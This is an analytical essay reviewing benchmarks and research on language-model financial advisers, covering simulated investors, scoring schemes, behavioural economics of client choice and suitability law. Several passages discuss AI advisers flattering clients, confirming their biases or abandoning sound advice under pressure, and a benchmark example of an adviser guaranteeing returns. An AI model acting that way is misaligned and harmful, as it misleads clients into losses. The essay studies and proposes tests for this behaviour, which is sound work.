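The simulation assumes that people do exactly what the model recommends. Each yearly request is a single message with no follow-up questions, and the model has no access to what it recommended the year before. Choukhmane and colleagues leave the effect of advice on actual decisions to future work.

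### The same investor with and without an adviser

Gong and colleagues built ShijianBench to include the investor's reaction. It simulates 27 investors, one for each combination of three risk profiles, three levels of financial literacy and three levels of wealth. Each starts with cash and can trade about 2,000 Chinese investment funds at their actual prices from February 2021 to January 2026.

Four language-model agents together simulate each investor. One focuses on possible losses, one on possible gains, and one on what other people are doing. The fourth weighs their arguments and decides. When the agents disagree strongly, the investor is more likely to hold off or consult the adviser. The adviser's reply can change the investor's beliefs, and those changes affect later decisions.

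The benchmark runs every investor twice through the same market, with the adviser and without one, and calculates the paired uplift:

uplift = average over investors of (result with the adviser − result without)

In one case, a cautious investor with 200,000 yuan has 65 percent of it in funds but wants 60 percent in cash. The adviser suggests selling in two stages, and the investor sells 25,000 yuan of funds that day. In the other run, the same investor does nothing. The adviser's effect is the difference in fund exposure, 12.5 percentage points. Fund prices then move identically in both runs, so an adviser gets no credit for gains the investor would have made anyway.

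The total score is 70 percent investor outcomes, 20 percent business and 10 percent content. The investor-outcome score is 60 percent uplift in returns and 40 percent reduction in drawdown. The business score reflects whether investors follow the advice, are satisfied with it, stay on the platform and keep their money there. For the content score, GPT-4o grades the conversations for accuracy and personalisation, with personalisation given more than twice the weight.

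A compliance gate overrides all of this. If an adviser even once promises a guaranteed return, pushes a client into unsuitable risk, invents facts, uses high-pressure sales tactics or asks for information such as passwords, its total is zero. In an illustrative case, an adviser tells a panicking client who has 90 percent of their money in a single high-risk fund to put in the rest, and guarantees a recovery. If the fund had rebounded, a score based only on outcomes would have rewarded this advice. All eight advisers in the experiment passed the gate, so it didn't affect their ranking:

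| Adviser | Investor outcomes | Business | Content | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral information | 61.0 | 48.7 | 15.4 | 54.0 |
| General rules | 60.5 | 48.4 | 20.8 | 54.1 |
| Personalised rules | 64.9 | 50.3 | 56.3 | 61.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 64.1 | 50.2 | 81.0 | 63.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.1 | 50.8 | 76.7 | 62.7 |
| GPT-5 | 64.1 | 50.4 | 68.2 | 61.8 |
| Fin-R1 | 58.7 | 51.1 | 51.0 | 56.4 |
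| FinGPT-MT | 58.9 | 50.8 | 41.7 | 55.6 |

The personalised rules are a fixed program that adjusts its guidance to the client's risk profile, holdings and recent losses. The program did slightly better than the best language models on investor outcomes, although the judge rated its conversations much lower. DeepSeek's 1.9-point lead in the total comes entirely from its content score, which adds 2.5 points to the difference. Gong and colleagues report that DeepSeek and Claude stay in the top two places under several other weightings, but all of these give content at least 10 percent.

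The rules' lead of 0.8 points on outcomes is too small to show that they were better, since the averages cover five runs and have no margins of error. The language models may also have had better outcomes in some conditions. In the flat market between October 2022 and September 2024, DeepSeek's total was 5.9 points higher than the rules' total, more than its usual lead in content would explain.

Fin-R1 and FinGPT-MT, two small models with financial training, had the highest scores for business but the lowest for investor outcomes, where they fell below even an adviser that gave only neutral information. They led most of the others on business by less than a point and trailed the leading models on outcomes by more than five. A platform that judged its adviser by whether customers stayed and followed the advice could therefore choose one that left them worse off.

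Gong and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.14 between the language models' ranks on investor outcomes and their ranks on total score, but the published averages give 0.6. Neither figure means much with only five models, three of which are within 0.02 points of each other on outcomes.

The outcome scores are also hard to convert into money. The benchmark turns each uplift into a score out of 100 using constants that the paper doesn't give, so it is unclear what score an adviser with no effect would get or how much extra return a three-point lead represents.

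### How far to trust the simulated investors

Gong and colleagues tuned the simulation using data on 7,199 real users of a Chinese investment platform, setting aside a fifth of them to check the result. They compared simulated and real investors on how risky their portfolios were, how much more often they bought on days of sharp rises, and how much more often they sold on days of sharp falls. The simulation scored 0.87, 0.72 and 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match. The overall realism score is higher, at 0.88, because half of it comes from GPT-4o's rating of the simulated investors' conversation, while the score for trading behaviour alone is about 0.80.

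None of these checks measures how real investors respond to advice, which is what the experiment depends on. A simulated investor could react realistically to a market crash and still be far too easy to persuade. These investors are language models that read every message closely, whereas the students in the laboratory study barely noticed whether their adviser knew their preferences. Language models also failed to predict reliably when He and colleagues' volunteers would trade, which is another reason for caution.

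Paired runs ensure a fair comparison between advisers, but they can't correct for a simulated investor who reacts unrealistically to every adviser. Randomly varying the advice given to real customers would show whether their trades differ by as much as the simulation predicts. Gong and colleagues say that their benchmark does not replace tests with real investors.

### Faults that utility scores and choice recovery miss

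Suppose a 60-year-old client has modest savings and will need them for living expenses in two years. She says she enjoys risk and has repeatedly bought Tesla. An adviser that ranks Tesla first will score well on choice recovery, and may also score well on utility, because a utility function fitted to her purchases will probably imply a high tolerance for risk. An expert who checks stocks only against her stated preferences, as in the laboratory study, would also approve.

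The recommendation would score badly against life-cycle theory, which takes her age, income and savings into account. In a simulation, it would score badly if she followed it and Tesla then fell, but well if the period covered was good for the share. Asking her about risk a second time could show that her answer was unreliable, but not that she can't afford the loss.

Each approach can detect faults that Conv-FinRe's two scores can't:

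| Fault in the advice | What can detect it | Why Conv-FinRe's scores miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser misunderstands what the client says they want | Comparison with an expert's record of the client's preferences | The references come from purchases, not from what the client says |
| A small change in one answer transforms the advice | Asking the same client twice | Each client gives only one set of answers |
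| The client saves too little or cuts spending too far after losing a job | Life-cycle theory | The task is only to rank stocks |
| The advice prompts the client to sell in a panic | Paired runs with and without the adviser | The purchases are fixed before the model gives any advice |
| The adviser promises a guaranteed profit | A compliance gate | The scores use only the order of the stocks |

GPT-5.2 is the only model that both Conv-FinRe and the life-cycle study tested. It ranked last of the seven models in Conv-FinRe at recovering investors' purchases, yet in the life-cycle study its advice would have moved most people closer to what economic theory recommends. The tasks are too different to conclude that it gave good advice because it imitated investors less.

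## Whether an adviser should follow the client or correct the client

Choice recovery rewards an adviser for agreeing with the client, while a utility score can reward it for disagreeing. A company that trains an adviser on either score therefore takes a side in an old argument about whether advisers should give clients what they want or what is good for them.

### The case for following the client

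Clients know things about their own lives that an adviser doesn't, such as when the rent is due or which companies they refuse to invest in, and their choices can reflect this knowledge. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) accept this reasoning for simple choices, such as a child picking chocolate ice cream over vanilla, where nobody has grounds to correct her.

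Autonomy is a separate argument for following the client, and it applies even if the client is wrong. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, base their theory of welfare on the view that a choice deserves respect because the person made it, even if nobody can work out the aim behind it. They distrust letting an economist decide what someone's "true" utility is and use it to overrule that person's choices.

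Following a client is difficult because people's choices conflict. Beshears and colleagues give an example that fits many savings decisions. An investment takes away 4 units of satisfaction now and brings 6 a little later, and the person gives everything in the future half weight. A month ahead, the loss and the benefit are both still in the future, so the plan is worth (6 − 4) ÷ 2 = 1 and she decides to go ahead. When the day comes, the loss counts in full and the benefit still counts half, so the plan is worth 3 − 4 = −1 and she puts it off. An adviser who wants to follow her has to pick one of these two decisions. Bernheim and Rangel point out that asking her which should count doesn't settle the matter, because her answer is another choice made at a distance from the temptation.

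A more practical argument is that advice doesn't help a client who ignores it. At one company that Beshears and colleagues describe, two-thirds of the workers surveyed thought they were saving too little. A third of those workers planned to save more within two months, but almost none did. Elsewhere, a survey that explained how to collect an employer's matching contributions did not get non-participants to join the pension plan, even though they were missing out on free money. Suppose an ideal portfolio would earn each client an extra £400 a year but only one in ten would adopt it, while a less ambitious portfolio would earn them an extra £150 and half would adopt it. The average gain per client is £40 from the first and £75 from the second, so the adviser should recommend the second.

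This is a good reason to consider what clients will accept, but not to maximise choice recovery. An adviser with perfect choice recovery would always recommend what the client was going to buy anyway, so its paired uplift would be zero. The chance that a client will follow the advice matters only in combination with the improvement the advice would bring. Conv-FinRe can't measure that chance because its participants had no adviser.

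### The case for correcting the client

Some investment mistakes are expensive and predictable. Beshears and colleagues cite a survey in which American workers, on average, rated their employer's shares as less risky than a diversified fund. A worker who puts all her retirement savings into those shares could lose her job and her savings at the same time. When Enron, WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt and their employees' shares became worthless, workers at other companies did little to reduce their holdings in their own employers.

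People do learn from mistakes when the consequences come quickly. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and paying a fee cuts the chance of paying it again the next month by a third. People can't learn to save for retirement this way, because by the time they discover that they saved too little, they can't try again. An adviser can therefore help most with decisions that give clients little chance to learn from experience.

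Beshears and colleagues list five signs that a choice may not reflect a person's interests: the person accepted a default, the options were complicated, they had little experience, someone was marketing to them, or the costs and benefits fell at different times. Defaults can have a large effect. At four companies that began enrolling new workers in the pension plan automatically, 86 to 96 percent were members after six months, compared with 25 to 43 percent when workers had to sign up. If changing the default can reverse what most people do, neither decision is good evidence of what they want.

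Buying shares through an app has several of the same warning signs. There are thousands of options, investors get poor feedback on their choices, and the app may be promoting some of the shares. An adviser that is rewarded for agreeing with these purchases will learn to endorse the mistakes along with the sound decisions.

To correct a client, however, an adviser has to know better than the client and want to use that knowledge for the client's benefit. Research on human advisers gives reason to doubt that they meet either condition.

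### Human advisers who shared their clients' mistakes

In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) had trained auditors pose as clients with different portfolios and meet advisers. Some portfolios reflected a bias that makes money for advisers, such as chasing recent returns. Others, such as a large holding in an employer's shares or a set of cheap index funds, conflicted with the advisers' interests.

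The advisers failed to correct their clients' biases and often reinforced those that made the advisers money. They encouraged clients to chase returns, and they pushed actively managed funds with higher fees even when the client already had a low-fee, well-diversified portfolio.

*The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) found that Canadian advisers typically invested their own money the same way they advised their clients to. They traded often, chased returns and preferred expensive funds, and they continued to do so after they left the industry and no longer had clients to persuade. This suggests that commissions don't fully explain the advice they gave.

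The 2018 version of the paper by Linnainmaa and colleagues covers 3,276 advisers and 488,263 clients at two firms between 1999 and 2013. The funds in the advisers' own portfolios charged an average of 2.43 percent a year, slightly more than the 2.36 percent charged by their clients' funds. After fees and an adjustment for risk, both groups earned about 3 percentage points a year less than passive investments. If a passive fund returned 6 percent a year, £10,000 would grow to about £32,100 over twenty years, compared with about £18,100 if the return were 3 points lower.

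The identity of a client's adviser also explained more about how the client invested than the client's age, income, risk tolerance and financial knowledge did. To check that the advisers were causing this, the researchers looked at clients who had to change advisers because theirs had died or retired. A model trained to predict these clients' purchases would therefore learn much about the advisers' beliefs, including the mistaken ones.

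Linnainmaa and colleagues don't rule out conflicts of interest. Their data come from only two firms, and they note that a firm with poor incentives could hire people who sincerely believe in expensive funds. But if many advisers hold mistaken beliefs, a ban on commissions will improve advice less than governments hope.

### Whether language models confirm investors' biases

A language model could go wrong in the same two ways. Its developer may reward it for pleasing users, or it may have learned common mistakes from its training text. Changing the reward would fix only the first problem.

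Choukhmane and colleagues found that advice from GPT-5.2 would have moved most people closer to life-cycle theory, and Gemini 3 Flash gave similar results. This is good evidence against wholesale flattery, which one might expect because, as they point out, developers don't optimise these models to improve household finances. But the test put little pressure on the models. There were no follow-up messages, so no simulated client defended a bad idea against the model's objections.

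The sycophancy experiments in *The Price of Agreement* found more cause for concern when a model has information about what the user would like to hear. Theerthala also cites Zhou and colleagues (2025), who found that language models have financial biases of their own, such as overconfidence and anchoring (relying too heavily on the first figure one sees). Further training on financial data sometimes made these biases worse.

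Theerthala tried to train a small model, Qwen3-8B, to recognise and address users' biases. The training data were about 19,000 questions from Reddit's personal finance forums, with answers that other language models wrote in stages. One stage retrieved research on investor psychology. Another identified the user's emotions, how certain they seemed and what they probably wanted from the conversation, so that the answer could have a suitable tone.

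In tests of accuracy, fluency and personalisation, the trained model performed about as well as models two to four times its size. However, the same procedure produced both its training data and the reference answers in the automatic test, which gave it an advantage. The main reason to train such a model is to lead biased users to invest differently, but the evaluation didn't measure whether its answers would do that.

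A more direct test would send a model pairs of messages from the same client, with identical finances and goals. One message would ask neutrally where to invest. The other would add that the client is excited about a share that has just risen 20 percent and feels sure it will keep rising. The client's excitement is no evidence of the share's prospects, so a model that recommended the share only in the second case would probably be flattering the client. The test could then have the client object to the model's first answer, since a model may give sound advice and then abandon it under pressure.

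### Deciding which choices should count

Bernheim and Rangel offer a way to respect clients' choices without accepting every one of them. They distinguish the options from the circumstances of the choice, such as its timing, the order of a list or the presence of a default. One option is unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the circumstances. They prove that this rule never produces a cycle, such as ranking A above B, B above C and C above A, and that no other rule can rank more pairs of options without sometimes overruling a choice.

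However, the rule may produce very few rankings. If the investor whose penalties are both 0.5 chooses 23 times from the four-stock menu, there is a 69 percent chance that they buy C, the worst stock, at least once. A single purchase of C stops the rule from ranking any other stock above it. The multinomial logit has the opposite weakness, since it can treat a well-reasoned purchase of C as noise.

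To settle more cases, Bernheim and Rangel would leave out choices that people made while misunderstanding their options. For example, American visitors to Britain may look left before crossing the road and step in front of a car coming from the right. Stepping out doesn't reveal their preference, because they misunderstood where the traffic would come from. Bernheim and Rangel call a choice a mistake if it was made under suspect conditions like these and contradicts the person's choices under better conditions. Correcting a mistake therefore replaces the client's confused choice with the client's own clearer one, rather than with the adviser's preference.

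Any reason for leaving out a choice has to come from other evidence. A short test may show that the client didn't know an important fact, or the client may admit overlooking something. Reasonable people can also provisionally agree that some conditions are bad for making decisions, then check how much the conclusion changes if they include choices made under those conditions. Counting how often a client makes each choice isn't enough, because the client may have understood the options only when making the rare choice. Conv-FinRe's fit relies on frequency, so if a client usually chooses badly and occasionally chooses well, the fitted utility function will mostly reflect the bad choices.

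Beshears and colleagues suggest several more sources of evidence about what serves a person:

- what they choose when they have to make an active decision
- what they choose after long experience
- what similar people choose on average
- what they say they want
- what experts or well-informed clients would choose
- what a formal model implies once it has separated tastes from errors

Conv-FinRe uses only the last of these, and the only kind of error it allows for is random noise. Each source has faults. Averaging many people's choices, for instance, cancels out random errors but preserves any mistake that most of them make, such as holding too much of their employer's stock. Beshears and colleagues also propose giving a choice more weight when the person is confident in it, because people who chose cheap index funds in an experiment were more confident than those who chose expensive ones.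 Confidence is probably a worse guide among people who trade shares often, if they trade because they are overconfident.

Beshears and colleagues recommend that governments give advice only when the different sources tend to agree, and leave people free to ignore it, as a doctor does with a patient. They think governments should stay out when the sources conflict. A financial adviser can't stay out so easily, because the client expects an answer. The nearest equivalent to staying out is to explain the conflict to the client and ask about it.

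### What the law asks of an adviser

For regulated firms, the law already settles part of the argument. Article 25 of MiFID II, the European Union's main law on investment services, requires a firm to find out about a client's knowledge and experience, financial situation (including ability to bear losses) and objectives (including risk tolerance), according to the text published by ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator. The firm needs this information to recommend investments that suit the client. *Assessment of suitability and appropriateness*, which sets out more detailed rules, requires the firm to have a reasonable basis for concluding that each recommended transaction meets those objectives and that the client could bear the financial risk.

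*2111. Suitability*, a rule from FINRA, the body that oversees brokers in the United States, requires brokers to have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation suits the customer's investment profile. The profile includes the customer's age, other investments, tax status, time horizon, need for ready cash and tolerance for risk. The rule does not apply to recommendations covered by Regulation Best Interest, which requires brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when making a recommendation and not to put their own interests first.

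Under these rules, past purchases count as information about a client, since FINRA's list includes the customer's other investments and investment experience, but the adviser doesn't have to predict the next purchase. Conv-FinRe's utility function also leaves out the client's ability to bear losses, so the rules may still bar the adviser from recommending a stock at the top of the client's utility ranking.

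A client's enthusiasm does not make a product suitable. Better Regulation's *Transactions on unsuitable products* (2016) considers a client who wants to go ahead with an unsuitable investment. Its answer begins with the requirement that firms recommend only investments that suit the client, particularly the client's risk tolerance and ability to bear losses.

Suitability is a threshold, so of ten stocks, six might be suitable for a client, or none. An adviser could first exclude the unsuitable stocks, then rank the rest by the client's own preferences, which would both correct the client and respect their choices. Conv-FinRe can't test whether a model excludes unsuitable stocks, because every answer has to rank all ten.

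A regulated firm still has these duties when it automates its advice. ESMA's *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* cover robo-advice, which they define as advice or portfolio management that a firm provides wholly or partly through an automated system that clients use. But an investor in Britain who asks an unregulated general-purpose chatbot about a share may have no legal right to a suitable answer.

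### A cautious saver who buys last week's winner

Suppose a saver has £20,000 for a house deposit that she will need in two years. She describes herself as cautious and says a 10 percent loss would upset her. Yet for eight weeks in a row, she has bought whichever stock rose most the week before. Each week's options have resembled the four-stock example, in which A rose most and was the most volatile, while D rose least and was the safest.

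Both of Conv-FinRe's scores would favour her usual purchase, as with the client who kept buying Tesla. Because she always buys the most volatile stock, the fit gives her a negative penalty for variance, and A comes first in her utility ranking.

The three positions would lead to different advice:

| Position | Stock ranked first | What the adviser says | What the adviser asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the client | A | A rose most last week and is the kind of stock she usually buys | How much she wants to invest |
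| Correct the client | D | One good week is a poor guide to the next, and she can't afford a large loss before she buys the house | Whether she understands the risk |
| Find out which choices count | D, for now | Her purchases don't fit what she says about risk | Why she buys the winners, and what she would choose from a different list |

The adviser that corrects her uses the risk-sensitivity ranking from the earlier example, which starts with D and B and has A and C tied for last. If the adviser breaks the tie by putting A third and she keeps buying A, the adviser's reciprocal rank will be 0.33 every week. Random rankings would average 0.52, so by choice recovery the adviser would look as if it knew nothing about her.

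The third adviser starts with D because what the client says, what an expert would recommend and her need for the money all point towards caution. Only her purchases point the other way. Her answers could change the advice.

She may believe that a stock that did well last week will probably do well again. If so, the adviser can show her how often that has been true and ask her to choose again. If she then picks D, her earlier purchases were mistakes in Bernheim and Rangel's sense, and the adviser can disregard them without imposing its own preferences.

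She may have bought the winners because her app puts the biggest risers at the top of the screen. To test this, the adviser could show her the same four stocks in alphabetical order, with a year of returns and the largest fall for each. If she chose differently, that would suggest the app's display had been influencing her. If she chose A again, the display would be a less likely explanation.

Or she may understand the odds and enjoy picking winners. An adviser has no good reason to talk her out of that real preference, but she still can't afford to risk the deposit. If all £20,000 were in A and it fell by 15 percent, she would lose £3,000. The adviser could suggest setting aside £1,000 for stocks she enjoys following and keeping the rest safe. Even if those stocks lost half their value, she would lose £500, or 2.5 percent of her savings.

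She might also mention, for example, that she has £200,000 in another account. She could then bear much larger losses, and the case for following her choices would be stronger.

Without such a reserve, she probably shouldn't put the deposit in any of the four stocks. She needs the money in two years, so an ordinary savings account would suit her better than even D, and a good adviser would tell her so before ranking the stocks.
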